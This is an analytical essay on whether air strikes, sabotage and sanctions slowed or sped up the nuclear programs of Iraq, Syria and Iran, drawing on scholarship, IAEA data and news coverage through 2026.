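Israel had already tried less drastic measures. In April 1979 its agents damaged the reactor core with explosives in a French warehouse, but the project continued. Israel also threatened European suppliers and is widely believed to have killed scientists working for Iraq. Iranian jets attacked the site in September 1980 but hit only secondary buildings. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s dropped 16 bombs on the reactor, which had not yet started up. The attack took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

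### The secret program of 1981 to 1991

Three months later, Saddam brought Jafar back from prison and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and would secretly build a nuclear weapon. "From today, that's our goal," he said. Braut-Hegghammer, in an article quoted by the New Statesman, dates the weapons program to that month, when it got its own organisation, staff and funds, and a clear mandate from Saddam.

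According to Reiter, Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. But he gives no dates for these figures, so we can't tell from them how quickly the program grew or how much of the growth followed directly from the strike.

Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The Soviet security service, the KGB, taught the Iraqis to disperse factories and hide their heat from reconnaissance. The deception worked, and two years after the strike the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and expected that Iraq would need to buy another reactor from a foreign supplier to build a bomb.

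By then, Jafar's scientists had turned to enriching uranium. One of their main methods was electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter ones curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. The method works but needs a lot of equipment and electricity for each gram. They also pursued gas centrifuges. In 1985 Iraq also started designing a secret plutonium reactor, but dropped it three years later after only theoretical studies.

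*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) reports that Iraq's program fell behind schedule despite its new money. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, and they spent days in meetings blaming one another. When they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed an agency run by Kamil, and Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of them. Kamil ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere, and the program began to make progress.

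By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected them to be ready in 1993 or 1994, while the former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. After Saddam invaded Kuwait, his scientists launched a crash program that included an attempt to make a bomb from the French reactor fuel, but they ran out of time. In early 1991 the American-led coalition bombed the nuclear sites it knew about, and UN inspectors found and destroyed the rest.

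### Could Osirak have produced a bomb?

Reiter gives three reasons why the reactor would not have led to a bomb quickly. It was badly suited to making plutonium, inspectors and French technicians would probably have caught any attempt to make it, and France would then have cut off the fuel. The second reason is persuasive because such an attempt would have been hard to hide. To get enough plutonium for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods, weighing up to 20 kilograms each, in and out of the pool some 1,200 times. They would also have needed much more fuel from France than research required.

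Critics at the time replied that Iraq could shut the inspectors out, as it had for a few months after the Iranian raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed on site throughout, and that the IAEA afterwards accounted for all the fuel. His answer is good as long as Iraq wanted to keep its reactor running, but less convincing for a government prepared to seize the fuel it already had and accept the consequences. The strike did little to reduce that danger either, since Iraq still had French fuel to try to use in 1990.

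In *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Betts writes that Iraq had made no move towards building the plant it needed to separate plutonium on a significant scale, so destroying the reactor was "practically superfluous". He sees no evidence that the strike delayed Iraq's weapons program and thinks it may have sped the program up.

Iraq had probably done more than Betts implies. The CIA reported that Iraq had bought a radiochemistry laboratory from Italy in 1976 and had been working hard to acquire the means to extract plutonium, though a laboratory is far from a full extraction plant. Betts also suggests that Saddam might have had a weapon if he had waited one more year before invading Kuwait, which is much sooner than Jafar or Albright expected.

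### The case that the strike worked

Defenders of the strike argue that Iraq was seeking a bomb, Israel destroyed its reactor, and ten years later Iraq still had no bomb. Amos Yadlin, who flew on the mission and later ran Israeli military intelligence, wrote in 2025 that it "eliminated Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions", according to the Libertarian Institute's *Lessons Unlearned from Israel's Bombing of Iraq's Osirak Reactor* (2025). The captured records and the $10 billion program show that it did not. Reiter quotes a more careful claim from Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, that the strike delayed Iraq just long enough for the Gulf War to end its program for good.

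Jeremy Tamsett argues that the strike could have caused such a delay because, without Osirak, Iraq had to abandon plutonium for uranium enrichment, which presented harder problems of supply and engineering. Reiter considers this the best available defence of the strike but disputes much of the detail. For example, Tamsett assumes that Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate.

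But Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, accepts the central point. She finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. She still concludes that preventive attacks can increase the long-term risk that a state will get the bomb.

Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 doesn't show whether the strike delayed it. Reiter argues that Iraq would probably have failed by then even without the strike, because its scientists hadn't solved several problems that arise with both plutonium and enriched uranium, such as shaping the explosives that compress a bomb's core. Braut-Hegghammer blames much of the slow progress after 1981 on Saddam's way of governing, which left nobody able to plan a complex project or willing to report bad news. Those failings would have slowed a plutonium program too.

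### More effort, but a sooner bomb?

There is strong evidence that Iraq put more effort into its nuclear program after the strike. Within months, Saddam had freed his best physicist and given him a definite goal, and the workforce later multiplied. Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer rely partly on accounts from Iraqi participants, who had reasons to portray their earlier work as innocent and their later work as a response to aggression. But inspectors found the enrichment program after the 1991 Gulf War, so the evidence that it existed doesn't rest on those accounts alone.

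According to Braut-Hegghammer, the strike made Iraq start its weapons program sooner but take a harder, slower route. It brought a bomb closer only if the earlier start saved more years than the harder route added. She estimates that Iraq would have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. If we take that to mean 1995, the program would have needed about fourteen years from its start in 1981. The table uses invented start dates and durations to show when Iraq might have finished by an easier route if Israel had never attacked.

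| Start without a strike | 8 years' work | 11 years' work | 14 years' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1990 | 1993 | 1996 |
| 1986 | 1994 | 1997 | 2000 |
| 1990 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 |

The strike delayed an Iraqi bomb if Iraq would otherwise have had one before 1995, and backfired if Iraq would have had one later. If an easier route would have taken eleven years, starting in 1982 would have produced a bomb in 1993, so the strike would have delayed it by two years. Starting in 1986 would have produced one in 1997, so the strike would have brought it two years closer.

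One forecast from before the strike supports the view that the strike delayed Iraq. The CIA's *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs, and Options* (1979) found no hard evidence that Iraq had decided to build a bomb, and thought it unlikely to try before the late 1980s. But it warned that even vigorous efforts to deny Iraq the technology might not prevent it from having weapons by then if it wanted them. If that was right, Iraq's progress after the strike was well behind what had been possible. But the report called its own judgements largely speculative, and it was written before the war with Iran and before Saddam jailed Jafar.

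However, the easier route may never have been open. Braut-Hegghammer argues in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later acquired a better reactor free of inspections. Someone would have had to sell Iraq that reactor, and France had already declined to supply a gas-graphite one. Reiter accepts that frustration with the inspectors might eventually have pushed Iraq into a secret program even without a strike, but thinks it would probably have begun later.

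Israel's strike seems somewhat more likely to have sped up Iraq's weapons effort than to have delayed it, mainly because the effort was nearly dormant before June 1981, which makes the break-even formula easy to satisfy. But Saddam had oil wealth, wanted a bomb and was fighting a much larger neighbour, so he might well have begun a serious effort within a few years even if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

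The strike also left the outside world unable to see the program. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2005) wrote that the dispute is about whether a reactor under safeguards is more dangerous than a secret enrichment program, and that he would rather face the reactor. This is a sound objection to the strike even if it did delay the bomb, because a government that can't see a program doesn't know when it needs to act.

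### Why Syria did not follow Iraq

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished reactor that North Korea had helped build at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Syria had kept the reactor secret and is not known to have tried to replace it. Ramberg treats this as a caveat to the lessons of Osirak, arguing that force can end a country's nuclear ambitions if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild.

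Both countries lost a single reactor that depended on foreign help, so that alone cannot explain the difference, but Syria's reactor was much more useful for a weapons program. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium and had many French technicians on site. Al-Kibar was a gas-graphite reactor, the type Iraq had wanted and failed to get, and no inspector had ever visited it. Israel therefore destroyed much more of what Syria needed for a bomb, and Syria had far more to rebuild.

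Syria was also less able than Iraq to recover from the loss of its reactor. Iraq had oil money, hundreds of nuclear scientists and, later, suppliers in West Germany. Syria had much less money and expertise, and would have had to find someone to sell it another reactor while under international scrutiny. Braut-Hegghammer judged in 2016 that any Syrian attempt to revive the program was unlikely to succeed, because dictators who weaken their own state institutions struggle to manage such projects.

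However, a lack of expertise better explains why a country would fail than why it wouldn't try. Libya was less competent than Iraq but kept trying for three decades, buying equipment that its staff could not repair and sometimes did not unpack. Incompetence didn't deter Muammar Gaddafi, so it need not have deterred Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. Perhaps Assad was deterred because he had just learned that Israel could find and destroy a secret reactor.

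Another explanation is that Israel deliberately kept quiet. It had announced the Osirak strike, but did not publicly admit bombing al-Kibar until 2018. Syria said that the aircraft had hit an unused military building, and cleared the site. Israeli officials hoped that Assad would find it easier not to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public, which fits the experimental finding that provocations harden people's resolve. The silence may well have helped to avoid a war in the autumn of 2007, but it is a less convincing reason why Syria didn't rebuild. The United States published its evidence of the reactor in April 2008, and Assad is not known to have restarted the program after that either. Saddam told Jafar in private that he wanted a deterrent, and he could have wanted one just as much after an unannounced attack.

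Syria probably did not rebuild at first because it had no good way to replace the valuable reactor it had lost, and because fear of a second strike made trying less attractive. Civil war made rebuilding far harder after it broke out in 2011, but it cannot explain Syria's inaction during the three and a half years before that. Iraq had set up its secret program in three months, during its war with Iran. This explanation of Syria's inaction is less certain than the Iraqi history because none of the evidence comes from inside Assad's government.

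### What two cases can establish

Braut-Hegghammer hypothesizes that a state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive, while a state that can already make its own bomb material may rebuild quickly and with more determination. States in between could go either way. This fits both Syria, which is near the first group, and Iraq, which is in the middle. But when she proposed it, there had arguably been only three precise attacks of this kind by her count, including the wartime sabotage of a heavy water plant in Norway. Those cases suggested the hypothesis, so they can't independently test it.

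A single well-documented case can still refute a general claim. Iraq shows that destroying a key facility does not always end a program, and Syria shows that an attack does not always lead to a determined effort to rebuild. Documents can also show why leaders acted, as Saddam's conversation with Jafar does. It is much harder to estimate when Iraq would have built a bomb without the strike. More archives may not contain a timetable, because if Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq had no weapons plan before June 1981.

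## Iran under sanctions, sabotage and air strikes

Since 2006, governments trying to stop Iran's nuclear program have sanctioned its economy, infected its computers, killed its scientists and bombed its enrichment plants in two wars. For most of that time, Iran let inspectors into those plants, and every few months the IAEA reported how many centrifuges were running and how much uranium they had enriched. We therefore know much more about what followed each measure than we do for Iraq. But the inspectors' figures don't cover work on the bomb itself, and the reporting has almost stopped since June 2025.

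### Centrifuges under sanctions, 2006 to 2013

Iran wanted a nuclear option long before it faced sanctions over its nuclear program. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), traces the program's revival to the mid-1980s, when Iraq was attacking Iran with missiles and chemical weapons. In 1987 Mohsen Rezaei, commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, listed nuclear weapons among the things he would need to win that war. By 2003, when inspectors first saw the main enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran was planning to put about 50,000 centrifuges there.

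Iran suspended enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, but resumed in early 2006 with a single chain of 164 centrifuges. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions that December and tightened them in 2007, 2008 and 2010, mainly to keep nuclear and missile technology out of Iran. The United States and the European Union went further and cut off Iranian banks, and in July 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil. The following figures for Natanz come from IAEA reports. The last column is the running total of uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, weighed as the gas used in the centrifuges.

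| | Centrifuges installed | Centrifuges enriching | Enriched uranium made so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | 5,537 | 3,936 | 1,010 kg |
| November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 1,763 kg |
| November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 | 3,183 kg |
| November 2011 | about 8,000 | 6,208 | 4,922 kg |
| November 2012 | 10,414 | 9,156 | 7,611 kg |
| November 2013 | 16,428 | about 8,800 | 10,357 kg |

Sanctions clearly failed to stop Iran's nuclear program, but they probably slowed it. Iran had planned a much larger plant before the first UN sanctions, and ten years later it had installed only a third of the centrifuges. Nearly all of them were IR-1s, an unreliable model based on a 1970s design, partly because sanctions made it hard to buy materials for better ones. Critics often argue that pressure accelerated the program because Iran's output grew as the sanctions tightened, but it's hard to find anything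 in these figures that Iran would not have done anyway.

The threat of bombing had a more visible effect. In 2009 Iran admitted it was building another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, and told the IAEA it needed a site that could survive an attack. Fordow made the program safer from attack but added little to its output at first. At the end of 2013 Iran had installed about 2,700 centrifuges there but was using only 696 of them.

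### What Stuxnet cost Iran

Between November 2009 and late January 2010, Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz out of service, roughly one in nine of those installed. Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. Most analysts believe that the United States and Israel made it and that it destroyed many of those centrifuges. Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how many, because this model, the IR-1, often broke on its own.

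The IAEA's stocktakes allow a rough comparison of output before and after the losses.

| Period | Low-enriched uranium made per month |
|---|---|
| November 2008 to November 2009 | about 80 kg |
| November 2009 to October 2010 | about 120 kg |
| October 2010 to November 2011 | about 145 kg |

Experts have interpreted these figures differently. David Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that tracks Iran's program, first connected the missing centrifuges with Stuxnet. They concluded in 2011 that the worm had delayed the expansion of Natanz but had not stopped Iran's stock of enriched uranium from growing. Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), judged the damage small and temporary for such an elaborate operation. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), argued that Iran's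 enrichment capacity grew during the attack, and that Stuxnet may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses its engineers would otherwise have missed.

Albright's group looked mainly at how fast Natanz expanded, and Barzashka at how much it produced. Between late 2007 and mid-2009, Iran increased the number of centrifuges enriching uranium by about 100 a month, to 4,920. The number then fell and did not pass its old peak until February 2011, when it reached 5,184. At its earlier pace, Iran would have had about 7,000 by then. But a year later it had 8,808, slightly more than the 8,300 or so it would have had at that pace. By this crude measure, Iran lost between one and two years of growth in working centrifuges and then recovered all of it.

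Barzashka's claim that Iran benefited is harder to establish. The remaining centrifuges did produce more each, which could mean that engineers had found and fixed some faults, but Iran may just have retired its worst machines. Stuxnet may also have been damaging centrifuges already in 2009, in which case it was partly responsible for that year's low output and the later rise was a recovery. Barzashka has a good case that Stuxnet did little lasting harm to the program, but no one has identified an improvement that Iran made sooner because of the attack.

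Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers also killed four Iranian scientists and engineers linked to the program, and Iran blamed Israel. The number of working centrifuges more than doubled over those two years. The killings could still have had an effect, since the victims' expertise may have mattered most for work that inspectors could not count.

### The 2015 agreement and the American withdrawal

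In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. For ten years it could use no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges to enrich uranium, and for fifteen years it could not enrich above 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas. Iran removed about 13,000 centrifuges and shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

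Sanctions probably helped bring this about, since Iran's oil exports had fallen by more than half and Hassan Rouhani had won the presidency in 2013 promising to get the sanctions lifted. But the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran gave up far more under sanctions combined with this concession than it had under sanctions alone.

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored the American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to break them in small steps that it announced in advance. The table gives the weight of the uranium alone, so the old limit of 300 kilograms of gas equals 203 kilograms.

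| | All enriched uranium | Enriched to 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | about 120 kg | 0 |
| November 2020 | 2,443 kg | 0 |
| May 2021 | 3,241 kg | 2.4 kg |
| November 2022 | 3,674 kg | 62 kg |
| November 2023 | 4,487 kg | 128 kg |
| November 2024 | 6,604 kg | 182 kg |
| May 2025 | 9,248 kg | 409 kg |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,875 kg | 441 kg |

This is the clearest case of pressure backfiring in Iran's history. The agreement would have kept Iran's uranium stockpile below 203 kilograms and its enrichment below 3.67 per cent until January 2031, so it is unusually clear what would have happened otherwise. Iran might have cheated or left the agreement for some other reason, but inspectors had found it in compliance until then, and sanctions relief was its main reason for complying.

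The withdrawal could have this effect without frightening Iran into working harder. Iran already had the centrifuges in storage and the engineers to run them, and was holding back in return for sanctions relief that the United States then took away. The same sanctions could not have backfired in this way in 2010, when Iran wasn't holding back.

### Fakhrizadeh's killing and the move to 20 per cent

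On 27 November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist who Western governments believed had led Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Iran blamed Israel. Four days later, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered the government to produce at least 120 kilograms of 20 per cent enriched uranium a year and to install more advanced centrifuges. The law also required the government to restrict inspections unless Iran got relief from sanctions within two months. Rouhani's government opposed the law, but Iran started enriching to 20 per cent on 4 January 2021.

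The timing suggests that the killing accelerated the program, and Rouhani's opposition supports this, because it means the government had not simply been waiting for an excuse. But members of parliament had been working on the bill before Fakhrizadeh died. They called it a plan to lift sanctions, and its deadlines fell in the first weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, when Iran hoped to negotiate a return to the agreement. Iran had also enriched uranium to 20 per cent between 2010 and 2013, so it was regaining an old capability.

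The killing therefore probably brought the move to 20 per cent enrichment forward by weeks or months, because it made it hard for anyone in Tehran to argue for patience. The restrictions on inspectors may have mattered more. In February 2021 Iran ended the IAEA's right to visit undeclared sites at short notice and never fully restored it.

### The Natanz explosion and the move to 60 per cent

On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged many centrifuges. Iran again blamed Israel, and two days later announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent. It began within a week. Reaching 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the separation work needed for weapons-grade uranium. Iran had never before enriched beyond 20 per cent. According to NPR's *IAEA chief says inspectors will visit nuclear sites under Iran-U.S. interim deal* (2026), no other country without a weapons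 program has enriched uranium to 60 per cent.

The explosion slowed Iran's production of enriched uranium. The stock had grown by 525 kilograms in the three months to February 2021, but it grew by only 273 kilograms in the next three. Iran was producing less enriched uranium but enriching some of it much further. The IAEA considers about 42 kilograms at 60 per cent enough for one bomb if enriched further, and Iran passed that amount around May 2022, thirteen months after the explosion.

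Iran might soon have gone to 60 per cent without the attack. On 22 February, seven weeks before the explosion, its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said publicly that Iran might enrich to that level if it needed to. Talks on reviving the 2015 agreement also opened in Vienna on 6 April, which gave Iran a reason to escalate that month even without an attack on Natanz. Still, Khamenei had mentioned no date, and a government does not usually make such a large change two days after an attack by coincidence, so the explosion probably determined the timing. The move to 60 per cent is a better candidate for acceleration than the 2020 law because the capability was new.

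### Fear or bargaining?

Iran may have been enriching more uranium to protect itself, or to have something to trade for an end to sanctions. The Arms Control Association (2024) judged that Iran's first breaches of the agreement were meant to push the United States back into it, while its later activities seemed aimed at reaching the threshold of a weapon.

The pace of enrichment partly supports the bargaining explanation. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew by 52 kilograms in the six months to May 2023, but by only 14 kilograms in the next six, when Iran and the United States were arranging a prisoner exchange and the release of $6 billion in frozen Iranian money. If Iran had been enriching purely out of fear, it would have had little reason to slow down for such a deal.

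The increase that began in late 2024 is more ambiguous. Iran announced it after the IAEA's board censured the country in November, and added 226 kilograms in the following six months, more than in the previous three and a half years. That looks like bargaining too, but Iran was also losing a regional conflict. Israel had bombed Iran in October, and its targets included a building at Parchin where, according to the Washington Institute, Iran was believed to be doing renewed weapons research. Iran's ally Hezbollah had just lost most of its leaders, and the Syrian government fell in December. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, in *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter*, concluded that this conflict had made a decision to build a bomb more likely.

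Iranian officials also advertised how close they were to a bomb. Levite and Dalton quote a February 2024 television interview in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*. In it Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared a bomb to a car and said that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox. Such a boast could serve as a bargaining tactic or a warning to anyone planning an attack, but it would have been odd if Iran had been secretly rushing to finish a weapon.

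Bargaining looks like the better explanation for Iran's speedup until at least 2023, which suggests that sabotage did little to cause it. Sanctions may still have contributed, since Iran would have had much less to bargain for without them. Uranium that a government produces as a bargaining chip is just as useful in a bomb if the bargaining fails.

### The strikes of June 2025

By the spring of 2025 Iran had roughly 20,000 centrifuges, many of them several times as productive as the IR-1. Zimmt estimates that Iran could have enriched its stock to weapons grade in less than two weeks and was probably a few months from a first weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* estimates that a crude device would have taken some months to build, and a missile warhead a year or more. But it notes that Iran had stayed at this threshold for more than a year and that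 nobody had presented evidence of a decision to go further. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations to inspectors, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next day. It bombed nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in a twelve-day war, and on 22 June American aircraft dropped their heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow and Natanz. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working at the time, according to the Reuters report *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

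The Trump administration at first claimed that it had "totally obliterated" the program (Nephew 2025, *Iran's Nuclear Reconstitution Options*), but the Pentagon later spoke of a setback of up to two years. Nephew points out that Iran took most of two decades to build what it lost, so restoring all of it might take much longer than two years. Building only a bomb would take much less time. Iran would have to enrich a few dozen kilograms of uranium a little further, and Zimmt believes that it still has at least several hundred advanced centrifuges.

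Iran began repairs within months. Zimmt writes that it worked to restore some enrichment capability at Fordow and sped up construction at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. Iran had announced the complex in 2020 after an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall, so sabotage had driven part of the program underground before the bombing started. In late August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted, and the sanctions resumed a month later.

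### The 2026 war and the missing uranium

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger campaign. They killed Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him, and hit nuclear sites again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). On 7 April President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's "civilization" if it did not meet his demands. *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (von Hippel and Mousavian, 2026) argued that any country facing such a threat would want a nuclear deterrent. Mousavian once negotiated for Iran, but many of Iran's opponents would agree with him on this.

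A temporary ceasefire followed that month. In June, after the two governments reached an interim deal, IAEA director Rafael Grossi said inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen", NPR reported. But the deal did not get his inspectors into the bombed plants. By September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described a war in its seventh month, with Trump repeatedly threatening to strike Pickaxe Mountain.

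The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, but says it can't establish the stock's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). If enriched further, that amount would be enough for nine or ten bombs.

Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports an estimate by Albright's institute of where Iran's enriched uranium is. Between 265 and 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move them without large vehicles if it could get into the tunnels. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still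 reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, though the site is under constant surveillance.

The IAEA's position had not improved by the end of 2026. Grossi told its board in November that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station, which the bombing had not damaged. Murphy reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained in a joint statement that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the stockpile for a year and a half. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while facing military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

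The enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the 2025 war adds to the uncertainty. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, where most of the uranium may be, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA has never visited the plant, and the agency says it doesn't know the exact location or whether there is nuclear material inside, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

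### Delay against determination

Eighteen months after the first strikes, Iran is not known to have a bomb or a working enrichment plant. The bombing clearly reduced its nuclear capability. But Iran had not been trying to finish a bomb in June 2025, so its progress since then also depends on whether the attacks changed its leaders' minds about building one.

Suppose that a bomb takes $w$ years to build once Iran's leaders decide to build one, and that in any year there is a probability $p$ that they will decide. The chance of a bomb within $T$ years is

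$$1-(1-p)^{T-w}$$

If Iran needed six months to build a bomb and had a 5 per cent chance each year of deciding to build one (both figures are invented), it would have a 21 per cent chance of having a bomb within five years. If bombing lengthened the work to eighteen months, a rise in the yearly chance of a decision to 6.4 per cent would keep the five-year chance at 21 per cent, and any larger rise would make a bomb more likely than before. Over two years, however, the yearly chance would have to rise to 14 per cent to offset the delay.

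A small change of mind can therefore cancel out a year's delay, but only if there is enough time. The calculation also assumes that nobody interrupts the work once it starts, which is doubtful because the United States and Israel have already attacked twice. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* reports that Israeli policymakers use the phrase "mowing the grass" for recurring strikes that buy time without a permanent solution. Such strikes could prevent a bomb for as long as the attackers can see what Iran is doing and are willing to keep fighting. The loss of inspections makes Iran's work harder to see, though Israel has repeatedly shown that it has very good spies there.

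### The argument in Tehran

Zimmt gives the fullest account of how Iranians have argued about the bomb since the strikes. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei and a former defence minister, said that if he could return to the 1990s he would support building one. The month before, 71 members of parliament had called for nuclear weapons. After the 2026 attack Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament, argued that Iran had already suffered the consequences of building a bomb and should therefore finish building one. Mostafa Najafi, a commentator close to the Revolutionary Guards, said that being able to build a weapon without having one had invited attack.

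These arguments fit the theory that coercion fails when the target sees no safety in complying. Khamenei had long said that the United States was using the nuclear issue as a pretext to overthrow the Islamic Republic, and he cited Gaddafi's fate after Libya gave up its nuclear program. Because the United States abandoned the 2015 agreement, an Iranian official who argues for restraint has to explain why a new American promise would be more reliable.

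Other Iranians doubt that a bomb would protect them. Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior Revolutionary Guards officer, listed ten attacks on nuclear-armed states or their forces. Zimmt notes that some of his examples are weak, because an attack on American troops abroad is very different from one that could bring down a government. A stronger objection is that one bomb is not much of a deterrent. Ariabarzan Mohammadi, a University of Tehran professor, thinks Iran would need at least thirty and would have to test ten of them. It would have to make them while Israeli and American intelligence watched for any sign that it had started.

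The 2026 war also gave opponents of a bomb a new argument. Iran took control of the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil, and found that it could hurt the global economy without a nuclear weapon. Rezaei, who had asked for nuclear weapons in 1987, now says the strait matters more than "dozens of atomic bombs". Zimmt warns that some officials may be playing down the bomb's value to hide an effort to build one, but believes much of the disagreement is genuine.

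Parliament has been considering whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges Iran to accept inspections and not to build nuclear weapons. Members submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that the debate was intense in November, even though the American midterm results seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for the moment. The decision rests with Iran's leaders rather than parliament. On 23 November the head of a parliamentary committee said that several bills were ready and awaiting the leaders' decision, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

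### Rebuild, or build a bomb?

In *Dismantle, weaponize, or rebuild*, an analysis for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Azodi (2026) expects Iran to rebuild its nuclear program and again stop short of a weapon. Dismantling the program would mean giving up three decades of investment in exchange for foreign promises of reactor fuel, while building a bomb would invite more strikes and could lead Saudi Arabia to build one too. Rebuilding would preserve Iran's options and give it something to trade for sanctions relief. Azodi accepts that this strategy has failed to deter attacks, but considers the alternatives worse.

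Zimmt is less willing to predict the outcome. He thinks Iran's new leaders are more radical and more willing to take risks than their predecessors, and that surviving the war has made them more confident. Mojtaba Khamenei may not share his father's belief that it was enough to be able to build a bomb without building one. But Zimmt also thinks the new leaders understand the dangers of rushing to build a bomb and probably haven't decided whether to do it. He wants Israel and the United States to convince them that trying would put the regime's survival at risk.

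That threat would work only if Iran's leaders believed they would be safer without a bomb, and the two attacks have made this harder to believe. Neither Azodi nor Zimmt suggests how Israel could credibly assure them that they would be, although Azodi calls for an agreement that would reward Iran economically for lasting restraint.

Azodi's forecast seems more likely for the next year or two, because Iran would need to rebuild some capacity whatever its goal, and because bargaining explains much of its past behaviour. But his evidence can't rule out a decision to build a bomb. He points to rapid reconstruction and to work on the fortified plant at Pickaxe Mountain, which Iran would want whether it planned to bargain or to build a bomb. Inspectors could once have told which by measuring how far Iran was enriching its uranium and checking that none had gone missing, but they have been unable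 to do either since June 2025.

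## Comparative studies of strikes, sanctions and supply controls

Besides studying single cases such as Iraq and Iran, researchers have compared many nuclear programs, only some of which came under pressure. The best-known comparisons cover air strikes, sanctions and export controls, and none finds that pressure usually speeds a program up. But governments choose their targets, so the programs under pressure already differed from the rest, and researchers can easily mistake those differences for effects of the pressure.

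### Sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, some in peacetime and others during wars. They included any use of force by a state against facilities related to a nuclear weapons program if the attacker meant to delay the bomb. They assessed whether each attack made the target take longer to become able to build a bomb, considering both physical damage and indirect effects, such as foreign suppliers backing out.

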